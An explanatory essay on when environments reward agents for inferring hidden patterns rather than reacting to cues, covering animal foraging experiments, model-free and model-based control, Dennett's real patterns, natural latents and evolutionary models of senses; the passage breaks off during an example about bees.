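# When environments reward finding hidden patterns, and when an agent should reason instead of react

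## What is the difference between reacting to a stimulus and reasoning about what lies behind it?

Animals, people and many computer programs are agents, meaning that they take in information about their surroundings and act on it. The simplest agents have only a stimulus-response rule, inborn or learned, that ties an observable cue directly to an action. A more elaborate agent represents things it cannot observe, works out what would follow from several possible actions, and then picks one. Simple rules are fast, need few resources and are often good enough, so biologists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have had reason to ask why more elaborate agents exist.

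The answer seems to depend largely on the environment. Some environments contain a latent pattern, a regularity that no single observation shows but that explains or predicts many observations. An agent that finds the pattern can do better than one that responds to each cue separately. Other environments contain no such pattern, or none worth the effort of finding.

### From reflexes to reasons

A puff of air at the eye makes a person blink. The person did not learn this fixed reflex, and knowing that the puff is harmless does little to stop it.

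A learned habit is also a reaction to a stimulus, but one acquired through training. To test for a habit, an experimenter trains a rat for a long time to press a lever for food, then makes the food unpalatable. The rat is then returned to the lever, but pressing no longer delivers food, so the rat can't learn anything new from it. If the rat presses as much as before, psychologists count the pressing as a habit. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, report that extended training tends to produce this result, while animals with less training press less once the food is unpalatable.

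The philosopher David Papineau, in *Human Minds*, describes inborn and learned dispositions in the same terms. The animal tends to do B in condition C when it has a drive for outcome O, and the structure is the same whether its ancestors' experience or its own put the tendency there. He also brings out what such an animal lacks. Suppose that a primate shakes apple trees when it is hungry and throws apples at predators when it is threatened. A predator turns up and there are no apples on the ground. Shaking the tree would help, but hunger is the cue for shaking, so the primate does not shake. It has two useful pieces of causal information and no way of joining them. (Some joining is within reach of quite simple animals. A dog that approaches food, and has learned that a bell comes before food, will approach at the bell, even if no dog in its line ever gained anything by doing so.)

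Tracking a hidden state is different from reacting to a stimulus. A hidden state is the simplest latent pattern, a fact about the current situation that the agent cannot see and has to infer. Vertechi, Lottem and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task*, give the example of a lion that has just made a kill. The hunt has probably frightened off every other animal nearby. A lion guided only by recent reward would hunt the same ground again because it has just caught prey there, while a lion that represents the prey as gone would move on.

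An agent can go further and plan with a world model, an internal representation it can use to predict the results of its actions. Rats that have explored a maze without reward later learn the way to food faster than rats new to the maze. The psychologist Edward Tolman argued that rats form a map of a maze as they learn it, and an animal can search such a map. Dolan and Dayan describe rats that hesitate at junctions and look back and forth. At these points, cells in the hippocampus that respond to particular places also become active in sequence, representing places ahead of the rat. This looks like deliberation, meaning computation at the moment of choice that compares possible actions or conclusions.

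At the last step, the agent can state its reasons. An animal that sees smoke may come to expect fire. A person can also state the general rule, "wherever there's smoke, there's fire", which others can then challenge. If somebody points out that the smoke comes from a theatre machine, the person withdraws the conclusion. The smoke example comes from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* explains that in his late work he took the explicit general rule to separate human from animal inference. His phrase "space of reasons" names the domain in which people justify and challenge claims and actions, as opposed to the domain in which one thing merely causes another.

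The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a tower of four kinds of creature. Darwinian creatures adapt only over generations, Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error, Popperian creatures try out actions internally before risking them, and Gregorian creatures use tools that others have developed, above all language. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, warns that a tower can mislead because evolution branches, but he does find some nesting. Learning that one event predicts another is very widespread and occurs even in a nematode worm with 302 neurons. Learning from the consequences of one's own actions appears in fewer animals, all of which seem to have the predictive kind as well. The survey behind this lists what experimenters have demonstrated, so a gap in it is only weak evidence that an animal lacks an ability. A single animal can also have several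 of these designs at once; people, for example, blink, form habits and argue.

### Two patches

For example, a forager visits two patches of ground. Exactly one is rich at any moment, and from time to time they swap. The swap doesn't change how the patches look, so the forager can detect it only by trying them. Suppose for now that the rich patch always yields food and the poor one never does.

A habit learner keeps a running preference, which each visit nudges up or down. Vertechi and colleagues write a rule of this kind as

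V_new = (1 − γ) × V_old + γ × o

Here V is the preference for the left patch over the right. The outcome o is 1 for food on the left, −1 for food on the right and 0 for a failure. The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast old experience fades. After a long run of food on the left, V is high. When the left patch stops yielding food, each failure lowers V by only a fraction of its value, so the forager keeps returning for some time before it loses its preference.

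A pattern tracker represents which patch is rich now. If the rich patch always has food, one failure on the left shows that the patches have swapped, so the tracker goes right. The length of the good run doesn't matter, because later meals add no information to the first. If the rich patch is sometimes empty, a single failure is only partial evidence, and the tracker has to wait for more. How long it should wait depends on how often the rich patch is empty and how often the patches swap.

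An observer can therefore tell the two foragers apart, because only the habit learner tolerates more failures after a richer run. Vertechi and colleagues built a similar task in which mice could poke two ports for water. Only one port was active at a time. It gave water on most pokes, and each poke could cause a switch to the other side. In the first days of training, 18 mice behaved like habit learners and stayed longer at a port that had rewarded them more often. By the end of twelve days, the number of earlier rewards no longer affected how long they stayed. People playing a video-game version behaved like pattern trackers from their first session. When the experimenters silenced the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, in six trained mice, the number of earlier rewards again affected how long the mice stayed.

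This is good evidence that the mice stopped simply adding up rewards, but weaker evidence about what they did instead. Vertechi and colleagues point out that a habit learner with two separate learning rates could learn to let one reward wipe out all earlier failures, and could adjust how much each failure counts. It would then behave much like an agent that infers a hidden state, though they regard it as using a different algorithm to arrive at an analogous computation.

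An older experiment by Brunswik raises a related difficulty. *Biologically plausible gated recurrent neural networks for working memory and learning-to-learn* uses his data on 48 rats in a T-shaped maze whose food moved from one arm to the other several times. The rats needed fewer trials to adjust to the later moves, as if they had learned that the food could move. But the food stayed in the first arm for 24 trials, and later stays lasted 16 and then 8, so even a habit learner would have had less to unlearn after the later moves.

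### Model-free and model-based control

Reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent can learn to choose actions that bring reward, has its own vocabulary for part of this. Model-free control works from stored values. The agent keeps an estimate of how much reward it can expect from each situation or action, and corrects the estimate by a prediction error. In its best-known form, leaving out any discount for delay, the error is

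δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward just received, s is the situation the agent was in and s′ the one it has moved to. The estimate for s′ stands in for all the rewards still to come, which saves the agent from having to wait for them. As Dolan and Dayan put it, model-free control replaces computation with memory. The price is that a stored value reflects past rewards, and only fresh experience can change it.

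In model-based control, an agent uses a model of the world to plan from its present situation. It traces out what each action would lead to and what it could do next, then adds up the rewards along each branch. Because it values outcomes at the moment of choice, it adjusts at once when an outcome loses its value. But the number of branches grows quickly with each further step, and so do the demands on attention and working memory.

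In the two-patch case the habit learner is plainly model-free. A planner would be model-based: it would consider which patch is probably rich, how far away it is, and whether food is what it wants at the moment. Suppose that the forager has eaten its fill and is now thirsty, and that the poorer patch has a stream. The planner goes to the stream. The habit learner keeps heading for whichever patch has fed it best. (Psychologists do not think that every habit consists of stored values. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* reports evidence that people use stored values and also string actions together into ready-made sequences.)

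The pattern tracker is harder to classify. It uses some knowledge of the structure of its world, which seems model-based. But once it has inferred that the left patch is rich, it needs only the rule "if left is rich, go left", which is as much a look-up as any habit.

### Having the structure without doing the thinking

Representing latent structure is easy to confuse with deliberating at the moment of choice. Chess requires deliberation but has no hidden state, since every piece is visible and the difficulty is working out what follows. The pattern tracker has a hidden state but doesn't need to deliberate.

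In the task that *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* describes, mice first chose left or right, and each choice usually led to a particular one of two water ports, up or down. For much of the time, one port was far more rewarding than the other. A mouse could plan by working out which side led to the better port. But because the links between sides and ports stayed fixed, a mouse that had inferred which port was better could also choose a side by following a fixed rule. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* argues that such strategies may be hard to distinguish from planning by behaviour alone. It suggests, among other things, occasionally changing which first choice leads where, because a fixed rule then stops working, while a planner that keeps its model up to date can adjust.

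This is possible because an agent can store the results of earlier work. Beren Millidge distinguishes two kinds of optimisation in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay written at the AI company Conjecture. In direct optimisation, the agent works on each situation s afresh, searching for the action a that maximises some measure of success U(s, a). Amortised optimisation does the heavy computation beforehand, using many situations paired with good solutions to fit a function f that maps situations to solutions. In a new situation, the agent just computes f(s), and the result is called an amortised response. The initial computation may be large, but it is spread over every later use.

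*Clarifying mesa-optimization* gives an example from chess. A grandmaster with one second to move cannot search through many lines of play, but the move will probably still be decent, because years of earlier play, much of it slow, explicit search, have shaped the grandmaster's sense of what to do.

Millidge notes that a chess program that searches needs only the rules and a great deal of computing power, whereas an amortised player would have to train on millions of games. The amortised player also depends on new positions resembling those it has learned from, but it needs almost no computation to choose a move. He relates amortised optimisation to model-free control and direct optimisation to model-based control, and observes that practical systems commonly combine them, for instance by using a stored policy to suggest which moves a planner should examine first. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct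 vs Amortised Optimisation"* adds that search can also produce better examples for training the stored policy.

A forager moving between patches might work out once, by careful comparison, that it should leave after two failures in a row. From then on it just counts to two. The count represents the hidden state well enough, but the forager no longer compares anything when it leaves. If a flood doubles the walk between the patches, two may no longer be the right number, and a forager that only counts will not notice. When Vertechi and colleagues put a barrier between the ports, their mice stayed longer, as they should have, by about 0.4 of a failure on average. The mice could have adjusted by reconsidering or by gradually learning a new number.

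### Where stored answers come from

The forager need not have worked out its response for itself. Selection, meaning any process that keeps better-performing designs and discards others, can produce the response instead. The blink reflex, for example, was kept because it protected our ancestors' eyes, without anyone having compared blinking with its alternatives.

Natural selection and the training of an artificial neural network are both selection in this broad sense. Each starts with designs that do badly, measures performance in some way, and ends with designs that do better, without anyone having to write down the solution. According to Godfrey-Smith, Dennett held that the same pattern of trial, test and retention underlies all adaptive improvement, from changes within a single lifetime to those over the history of a species.

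Natural selection and gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, differ in where the changes come from. Natural selection needs a population. Mutation produces variants without regard to which of them will do well, and those that leave more offspring become more common. Gradient descent needs only one network. After each batch of examples, the algorithm calculates which direction of change in each of the network's adjustable numbers would reduce the error, then shifts them all slightly that way, replacing the previous settings. Because these changes are directed and no networks compete, gradient descent fits awkwardly with Dennett's stronger claim, though it still meets the looser definition.

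In both cases, performance depends on what the agent does. A forager that counts failures and one that reasons about the patch will do equally well if they leave at the same moment, except for the resources each uses to run its machinery. A design that uses more resources must therefore improve the agent's actions enough to justify them, which raises two separate questions. When does an agent benefit from finding and representing the hidden structure of its environment? And when does it benefit from reasoning at the moment of choice, when it may already have a stored answer?

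## What must an environment be like for a hidden pattern to be worth finding?

Four conditions seem to decide whether an agent gains anything by finding a hidden pattern:

- The situations it meets look too different from one another for it to store a response to each.
- A shorter description than the full list of situations generates them.
- The pattern lasts, or comes back, long enough for the agent to use it.
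- Different hidden states call for different actions.

If one of these conditions fails, either a simpler agent does about as well or no agent can do well. In *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis*, Seth discusses a similar but shorter list from Godfrey-Smith, who requires that the hidden conditions affecting an organism's well-being vary and that they have a stable link to what the organism can observe. The stable link matters for the second condition above, because an agent can only infer a hidden state from what it observes if the state leaves reliable signs.

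### Too many situations to store

Suppose a forager meets plants of two equally common species, one edible and one poisonous. Each plant has ten visible features that each take one of two forms, such as hairy or smooth leaves. If the features can occur in any combination, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible appearances. A forager with a lookup table, meaning a separate stimulus-response rule for each appearance, needs 1,024 entries and some way to fill them in. At ten plants a day, it would take more than three months to meet 1,024 plants, and longer to see every combination, because some would repeat before others appeared. Each extra feature doubles the table, so with twenty features it would have over a million entries, and meeting that many plants at the same rate would take at least 280 years.

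A forager that represents the species needs two entries, "if edible, eat" and "if poisonous, leave", and a way to infer the species. The inference can be crude. Suppose the two species typically have opposite forms of every feature, and each feature takes its typical form 80% of the time, independently of the others within a species. A forager that picks the species most of the features indicate, and guesses when they split five to five, will be right about 98% of the time, compared with 80% if it relied on a single feature. It can also judge a combination it has never seen, for which the table has no entry. The forager does have to learn which species each form of a feature indicates, so it needs about a dozen facts in all, compared with 1,024 for the table.

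Surface variety alone does not make a hidden pattern worth finding. Seth recalls Herbert Simon's example of an ant on a beach, which goes right if there is a clump of sand on its left and left if the clump is on its right. The ant meets endless arrangements of sand and its path looks very complicated, but these two rules are enough because the ant can see the only thing that matters to it, which side the sand is on. If every poisonous plant had a red stem, a forager could likewise look at the stem and ignore the rest. And if only six of the 1,024 combinations grew in its valley, it could memorize those six plants.

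### A shorter description

Now suppose that somebody had tossed a coin for each of the 1,024 appearances to decide whether plants of that kind are poisonous. Knowing about 1,023 of them would tell the forager nothing about the last one. No description of what is safe to eat is much shorter than the table, so the forager has to memorise it or take its chances. (A trained neural network can likewise memorise its examples or come to rely on a rule that also covers new ones.)

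In *Efficient Cognition* (2018), the philosopher Armin Schulz argues on evolutionary grounds that an animal that makes decisions using representations can replace many separate rules with a few general ones, which saves cognitive resources and makes it easier to adjust when the environment changes. The plant example shows both advantages. If the forager became immune to the poison, it would have to change only one entry if it represented the species, but at least 386 if it used a table, because that is the number of appearances in which most features point to the poisonous species.

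The best reply, I think one would have to say, grants the saving and denies that representation is what provides it.

A device that adds up ten cues and triggers eating when the total passes a threshold makes the same choices as the forager that infers a species, and it is just as compact. No part of it needs to represent a species, and it could evolve directly by natural selection. Seth similarly warns that complex behaviour need not come from a complex mechanism. On this view, efficiency explains why animals have compact rules, but not why any of them have representations.

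The reply is strong when only one action depends on the hidden state, but it weakens when several do. If the forager also has to decide which plants to store for winter and which to keep its young away from, three separate devices would each have to add up the same ten cues. One shared total could serve all three decisions, and a total used to choose many different actions starts to look a lot like a representation of the species.

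### Lasting long enough, and mattering enough

We can use the earlier two-patch example to measure the value of tracking. Each visit yields a reward of 1 at the rich patch and 0 at the poor one, and the patches swap every 20 visits. Suppose the habit learner needs five failures before it shifts. (With γ = 0.2, five failures reduce a preference near 1 to about a third.) It then goes unrewarded on five visits in every block of 20, while the pattern tracker goes unrewarded on one.

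| How the rich patch changes | Habit learner, average per visit | Pattern tracker, average per visit | Gain from tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps every 20 visits | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Swaps every 200 visits | 0.975 | 0.995 | 0.02 |
| A fair coin picks it at every visit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

These gains are upper limits because they leave out the resources used for tracking. If tracking reduced the gain by 0.05 per visit, it would still be worthwhile with blocks of 20 but not with blocks of 200. In the coin case, the hidden state at each visit matters a great deal, but it's gone by the time the forager could use it. So tracking helps most in a world that changes fairly often but is stable between changes. The philosopher John Dewey, on whom Godfrey-Smith draws, also thought that inquiry needs a mixture of the regular and the uncertain.

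A pattern can persist even when the state keeps changing. If the patches swapped between rich and poor at every visit, a forager that had noticed the alternation would eat every time. The tracker described above, which assumes that the patch that was rich a moment ago is still rich, would eat at most once and then always choose the wrong patch.

The gain from tracking also shrinks as the patches' rewards get closer. With blocks of 20, the gain is 4/20 of the difference between the rewards, so if the poor patch yielded 0.95, tracking would add 0.01 per visit. If both patches yielded the same, tracking would add nothing, however accurate it was.

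The figure of 0.2 depends on which rival the pattern tracker is compared with. A forager that stays after food and switches after any failure also loses one visit per block, and it needs only two stimulus-response rules. This strategy does worse once the rich patch is sometimes empty. If the rich patch has food on 80% of visits, a forager that leaves after every failure will make about one visit in six to the poor patch even when no swap has happened, and will average 0.67 instead of 0.8. To do better, it has to weigh failures as the pattern tracker does.

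### Information that makes a difference

In *Dependence of Adaptability on Environmental Structure in a Simple Evolutionary Model*, Fletcher, Zwick and Bedau tested how much the environment matters by varying the landscape while keeping the design of their simulated agents the same. The agents lived on a grid and ate whatever food they landed on. Each could see which of four grades of food was at its own site and at each of the four neighbouring sites, which gives 4^5 = 1,024 possible views. Its genes were a lookup table with one jump for each view. Agents that found enough food reproduced, and their offspring inherited the table with occasional random changes. After every meal the program moved the agent to a random site, so memory could not help.

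To measure the variety of a landscape, they used Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of sites at which an agent would have the view v. H is 0 if every site looks the same and 10 bits if all 1,024 views are equally common. Adaptability is the proportion by which the largest population that evolved in a landscape exceeded a population whose agents perceived at random. The average amount of food per site was the same in every landscape.

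Results from the first set of landscapes matched the expectation that adaptability would be highest at a middling level of variety. Adaptability was zero where the food was flat, rose with variety up to 5.73 bits, dropped to about half of that peak at 7.09 bits and almost vanished where the food was random. A later landscape, with 64 short waves of food in each direction, had only 2.00 bits of variety, less than the 2.65 bits of a landscape with a single broad wave. But the agents adapted to it better than to any other wavy landscape.

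Fletcher and colleagues explain this by two further properties, ambiguity and value. On the single broad wave, the slope is so gentle that all five sites usually look alike. The same view occurs on both sides of the hill, so the best jump could be in either direction. In many places, even the best jump falls short of the top. With 64 waves, each view has one best jump, and it always lands on a peak. Information therefore helps to the extent that it clearly indicates an action worth taking.

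They measured only the variety, so the explanation fits their results, but they didn't test it directly. Another experiment gives it some support. When they replaced more and more sites in a wavy landscape with either flat or random food, adaptability fell steadily in both cases. The agents had only tables, so the results help show when information is worth using, but they are much less informative about when an agent should replace its table with something more compact. The tables did rather well, but the landscape never changed, selection had a long time to fill in the entries, and many of the 1,024 views never came up in some of the landscapes.

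### Would another agent find the same pattern?

An environment may have more than one pattern worth finding, since two agents might divide up the same environment differently and both do well. Whether that can happen depends partly on what a pattern is.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than listing the data in full, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. His examples are pictures made of 900 black or white dots, arranged in vertical bars with some random noise added. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the bars are fairly clean, it is shorter to send "ten black, then ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions. If noise flips a quarter of the dots, an ideal code still needs only about 730 bits plus the short description of the bars. If it flips half of them, encoding the exceptions takes 900 bits,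 so describing the bars saves nothing.

The saving can be much larger. In John Conway's Game of Life, a simple rule determines whether each cell in a grid is on or off at the next step, depending on its eight neighbours. A group of five "on" cells, called a glider, travels across the grid and returns to its original shape every four steps. An observer can predict where a glider will be by following it as a single object, without calculating every cell, though the prediction may fail if the glider runs into other cells that are on.

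Different observers may still settle on different patterns. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts frequent errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to calculate much more. Both can get rich, and Jones may even do better by placing more bets. Dennett takes an animal example from William Wimsatt, in which an insect-eating bird tracks insects one at a time, while an anteater averages over an area full of ants. Dennett even allows that two people could use patterns that disagree about particular cases, with no deeper fact to show which of them is right. On his account, whether a pattern exists doesn't depend on the observer, but which pattern an agent uses depends on its senses, its knowledge, how much errors harm it and how much calculation it can do.

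Dennett's idea remains influential. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, describes human learning about the environment as extracting real patterns from sensory data. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) is more critical, and argues that the practice of data scientists complicates Dennett's treatment of a simple high-level model as a compressed version of the detailed behaviour beneath it.

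Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, define patterns by prediction, and get a much stronger result. They consider a process that produces a sequence of observations. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow:

P(future | h) = P(future | h′)

The two patches give an easy illustration. While the rich patch always has food, each visit shows the forager which patch is rich. After ten visits there are 1,024 possible records of which one was rich each time. If the patches swap at random, with a chance of 1 in 20 at each visit, the whole record matters only through its last entry, so there are two causal states. If a fair coin picks the rich patch every time, all histories predict the same future and there is just one. Shalizi and Crutchfield regard such independent draws as the nearest thing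 to having no pattern. (Dennett's test gives a different view of the coin. A long record of tosses is incompressible as a single string, whereas the process that produced it is as simple as a process can be.)

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that causal states predict the future as well as the entire past does, and that no equally accurate grouping of histories needs less memory. They also prove that any grouping with the same accuracy and memory is identical to the causal states, except on histories that have no chance of occurring. If a forager groups together histories with different futures, its forecast is an average that is wrong for each of them. If it splits a causal state in two, it remembers a distinction that never changes its forecast.

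Under its assumptions, this proves that different agents would find the same pattern. The agents have to observe the same process, know its probabilities, and want to predict its whole future as accurately as possible with as little memory as possible. The process also has to be stationary, meaning that its statistics don't drift. Real agents often want less than that. If the patches swap after exactly 20 visits, the best predictor also has to track how far into the block it is, which gives 40 causal states and takes about 5.3 bits of memory. That predictor would never miss a swap, but it does better on only one visit in 20 than a tracker that remembers just which patch was last rich, so a forager might reasonably not bother. Shalizi and Crutchfield themselves point out that coarser states are enough for predicting a limited stretch of the future, and that one can easily construct tasks in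 which the best rule of action doesn't use causal states at all.

An agent also needs time to work out which state it is in. A newcomer to the 20-visit patches cannot know its place in the block until it has seen a swap. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) describes the temporary states that a predictor passes through while it synchronises with a process as reflecting the computational effort of doing so. A pattern is therefore worth finding only if it lasts longer than the search for it, though the search is sometimes short. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports that a trained language model tracked a hidden variable planted in text, but that knowing the variable's previous state helped only just after a change, because the words soon made the new state clear.

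### Patterns that translate

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, has proposed that agents will tend to agree more than Dennett's bettors do. According to *Natural Abstractions*, by Jenner, Lang and Chan, his central hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. He has a practical reason for wanting this to be true, since he hopes to understand an AI system's internal concepts well enough to find one that would make a good goal for it (*The Plan*, 2025).

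*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the most precise version of the idea. Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents that make the same predictions about what they will observe but explain their observations with different hidden variables, or latents. They ask when one agent can be sure that its latents can be expressed in terms of the other's. Their answer requires a latent to meet two conditions. First, once an agent knows the latent, each part of its observations must give it no further information about the other parts. Second, the agent must be able to recover the latent even if any single part of the observations is missing.

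The plants come fairly close to meeting the requirements. Within a species the features vary independently, which meets the requirement about the parts. A forager that sees only five of the ten features can identify the species about 94% of the time, so either half of the features is nearly enough.

To see why this guarantees a translation, suppose that either half of a plant reveals its species with certainty. Another agent explains the plants by a different variable, B, which accounts for every connection between the two halves. If B didn't determine the species, an agent who knew B could still learn the species from the top half, and so learn something new about the bottom half. That is impossible, because B already accounts for every connection between them. So anyone who knows B can work out the species.

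Wentworth and Lorell show that, without further constraints, these are the most general conditions that guarantee translation. This improves on merely hoping that agents will see the world alike, but it assumes that the agents already make the same predictions, which two animals with different senses may not. The theorem also doesn't show that either agent will pick a latent of this kind. A later version of *Natural Latents* offers only an intuitive argument that systems will often represent such latents if they have limited capacity to pass information along or have to cope when individual inputs fail.

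Part of the mathematics is also unsettled. A latent may be deterministic, meaning the observations fix it completely, or stochastic, meaning it contains some randomness of its own. Deterministic latents give much cleaner guarantees. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever a stochastic natural latent approximately exists, a deterministic one does too, which would have let them use the cleaner version without losing generality. In an update to their online introduction to *Natural Latents*, they report that the proof had a fatal flaw. The result still holds, and is easy to prove, when the conditions are met exactly, but few things outside mathematics meet them exactly.

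Jenner, Lang and Chan also criticise the programme's progress, its relevance to alignment and its research methods. When they wrote, more than three years into the work, nobody had yet run a major empirical test of the theory. The plant example suggests that such a test might succeed for patterns that, like a species, show up in many features at once. There is much less reason to expect another agent to have a concept for a pattern that shows up in only one place, or that only a very patient observer would find worth calculating.

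## When does natural selection favour animals that use information about hidden states?

Animals may not evolve to find a hidden pattern even when finding it would benefit them. Mutation first has to produce animals that respond to the pattern, even if only poorly, and those animals then have to leave more offspring than relatives that ignore it.

What the animal does with the pattern also matters. Some animals only follow a cue to the hidden state by an inborn stimulus-response rule. Others also learn which cues to follow, and a few may plan. Writers on the evolution of cognition often use "cognition" for all of these abilities, so it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

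### The environmental complexity thesis

In *Naturalism and teleology*, Godfrey-Smith (1996) presents the environmental complexity thesis, which holds that the function of cognition is to help an agent cope with the complexity of its surroundings. Predators come and go and food moves around, so an animal that can tell whether a predator is near or where the food is has an advantage.

The standing objection is that variation alone is not enough, partly because every environment varies. In *Adapting to Environmental Heterogeneity*, Desmond uses Darwin's example of wolves adapted to mountains to show that "mountainous" is shorthand for a pattern of changing altitude, vegetation, prey and competitors. Calling a trait an adaptation to variation therefore explains little unless we specify the pattern. Desmond reports that the biologist Massimo Pigliucci made the same point about plasticity, the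 ability of one organism to take different forms or behave in different ways.

The animal also needs reliable cues, a condition Godfrey-Smith accepts. But even a reliable cue may not be worth using if the animal can prepare for the worst all the time. A poisonous animal makes poison even when no predator is near, but its defence needs no sense organs and can't fail because of a misread cue. An animal that relies on cues must do better than this constant defence, and it isn't obvious that it could with a newly evolved, unreliable sense.

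### A jellyfish that can flee or stay

Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, put the two strategies into one model. Their example is a jellyfish that feels touches, some of which come from predators. It can flee, which uses a lot of energy, or stay, which may be fatal. Each combination of action and hidden state has a payoff in lifetime fitness:

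| | Predator present | Predator absent |
|---|---|---|
| Flee | v_h (a hit) | v_f (a false alarm) |
| Stay | v_m (a missed detection) | v_c (a correct rejection) |

Fleeing is better when there is a predator, so v_h is greater than v_m, and staying is better when there is none, so v_c is greater than v_f. A predator is present with probability p.

The established population consists of jellyfish that have no sense of touch and always swim briskly. This is the right response when a predator is present but wastes energy when there isn't one, so their average payoff is v_h × p + v_f × (1 − p).

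Now a mutant appears that can feel touches. Their strength varies in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 when there is no predator and on y, the mutant's discrimination, when there is one. If y is 0, a touch carries no information, and as y grows the two curves overlap less. Each unit of y lowers the animal's fitness by k, because the animal has to build and run the receptors.

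The mutant flees when a touch is stronger than some threshold. The neutral threshold is y/2, halfway between the two curves, and the bias x is how far the mutant's threshold is above or below that. Turner and colleagues call an animal with a negative x gullible, since it flees on weak evidence, and one with a positive x fastidious.

Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The mutant then stays with probability Φ(x + y/2) when there is no predator and Φ(x − y/2) when there is one. It differs from the constant swimmers only when it stays. Staying gains it v_c − v_f if there is no predator and loses it v_h − v_m if there is. So the mutant spreads if

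(v_c − v_f)(1 − p)Φ(x + y/2) − (v_h − v_m)pΦ(x − y/2) > ky

Dividing everything by (v_h − v_m)p gives the simpler condition

γΦ(x + y/2) − Φ(x − y/2) > κy

Here κ is the cost of the receptors on the new scale, k / ((v_h − v_m)p), and γ is

γ = (v_c − v_f)(1 − p) / ((v_h − v_m)p)

γ here (not the rate at which experience fades in the two-patch example) compares what an animal stands to lose by always fleeing with what it stands to lose by always staying, given how often predators come. Turner and colleagues assume that always fleeing is the better of these two strategies, so γ is between 0 and 1. They call γ the complexity of the environment and 1 − γ its regularity.

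"Complexity" here means how similar the two kinds of error are in how harmful they are, which is quite different from the ordinary meaning. An environment with just two states can be highly complex, and one with a thousand kinds of predator can be very regular if missing any of them is fatal and fleeing does almost no harm. The definition still captures the part of the thesis that matters for behaviour, which is that different states should call for different actions and that getting either of them wrong should be harmful.

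### Making the right mistakes

When γ is near 1, almost any mutant satisfies the condition. For example, with γ = 0.95 and κ = 0.10, the left side of the condition is 0.167 for an unbiased jellyfish with a very poor sense of touch (y = 0.5), and the required value is only 0.050. This agrees with the usual view that complexity favours cognition.

The case where missing a predator is much worse than fleeing for nothing needs more care. With γ = 0.43, κ = 0.10 and y = 1.6, the mutant must now score above κy = 0.160.

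| Bias x | False alarms | Missed detections | Score | Spreads? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unbiased) | 21% | 21% | 0.127 | No |
| −0.6 (gullible) | 42% | 8% | 0.168 | Yes |
| +0.3 (fastidious) | 14% | 31% | 0.063 | No |

False alarms are shown as a share of occasions without a predator, and missed detections as a share of occasions with one. All three animals have the same receptors and the same fitness penalty for having them. The gullible animal flees for nothing twice as often as the unbiased one. If predators are present a quarter of the time, it is wrong on about 34% of occasions, compared with 21% for the unbiased animal. It still succeeds because most of its mistakes are false alarms, which are less harmful than missed detections.

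Bias can therefore make up for poor senses. With these values of γ and κ, an unbiased jellyfish needs a discrimination of nearly 2 to spread, whereas one with the best possible bias needs only about 1.5. This partly answers the worry about unreliable new senses. But mutation has to supply a suitable threshold along with the receptors, as the fastidious jellyfish shows. Turner and colleagues conclude that regularity need not prevent cognition from evolving, but restricts which mutants can start it off.

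The result concerns only the use of cues. Turner and colleagues assume that the jellyfish does not learn, and it only has to compare a touch with a threshold. The presence of a predator is a hidden state, but the model does not require the jellyfish to represent it.

### How the same change can improve a sense or remove it

Once animals that use cues have replaced those that don't, selection acts on their senses and their response thresholds together. Better discrimination reduces both kinds of error, so its value depends on the sum of the fitness losses they cause. Shifting the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the best threshold depends on the difference between those losses.

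When predators become deadlier, errors do more harm in total, which favours better senses. But γ also falls, which makes a blanket defence more advantageous and favours having no senses at all. Turner and colleagues find that either can happen, depending on how good the animals' senses already are.

In one example, predators are present a quarter of the time. An animal that flees from a predator has a payoff of 70, one that misses it has a payoff of 35, and avoiding a needless flight is worth 10. That gives γ = 0.86. The predators then become deadlier, so that a missed detection has a payoff of 0, and γ drops to 0.43. This change affects two hypothetical populations of unbiased jellyfish, one that has only just evolved a sense of touch (y = 0.5) and one that has had longer to improve it (y = 2). Before the change, both do better than constant swimmers. Afterwards, the first population scores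 −0.145, so constant swimmers replace it and the sense of touch disappears. The second scores 0.202, above the 0.017 it needs to survive, and its senses keep improving towards a best value of about 5.2, up from 5.0 before the change.

On this account, we can't infer an animal's cognition from its present environment alone. Two related species might live side by side under the same threat, one with keen senses and the other with a shell, because their ancestors differed when the threat arrived. This fits a change in Godfrey-Smith's view. In *Complexity revisited* (2017), he still values the environmental complexity thesis, but regrets having placed it in a wider dispute on the side of externalism, which explains what goes on inside an organism by what is outside it.

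Turner and colleagues give examples that fit the model but do not test it. Mosquitoes that specialise in biting people can detect human odour reliably and have a strong tendency to attack whenever they smell it, as the model predicts when one outcome becomes especially valuable. Nobody has yet observed two populations change in opposite directions in response to the same rise in regularity.

### When inherited rules go out of date

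The jellyfish inherits its response to touch, which works as long as touches keep meaning the same thing. An animal that learns can find out what a touch means during its own life. The biologist David Stephens (1991) distinguished two kinds of environmental change that affect whether learning is useful: change within an animal's lifetime and change between generations.

For example, suppose a bee visits ten flowers in its life, and at any time only one of two colours has nectar. One kind of bee inherits a fixed preference for a colour. The other picks a colour at random on its first visit, then goes to whichever colour that visit showed had nectar.

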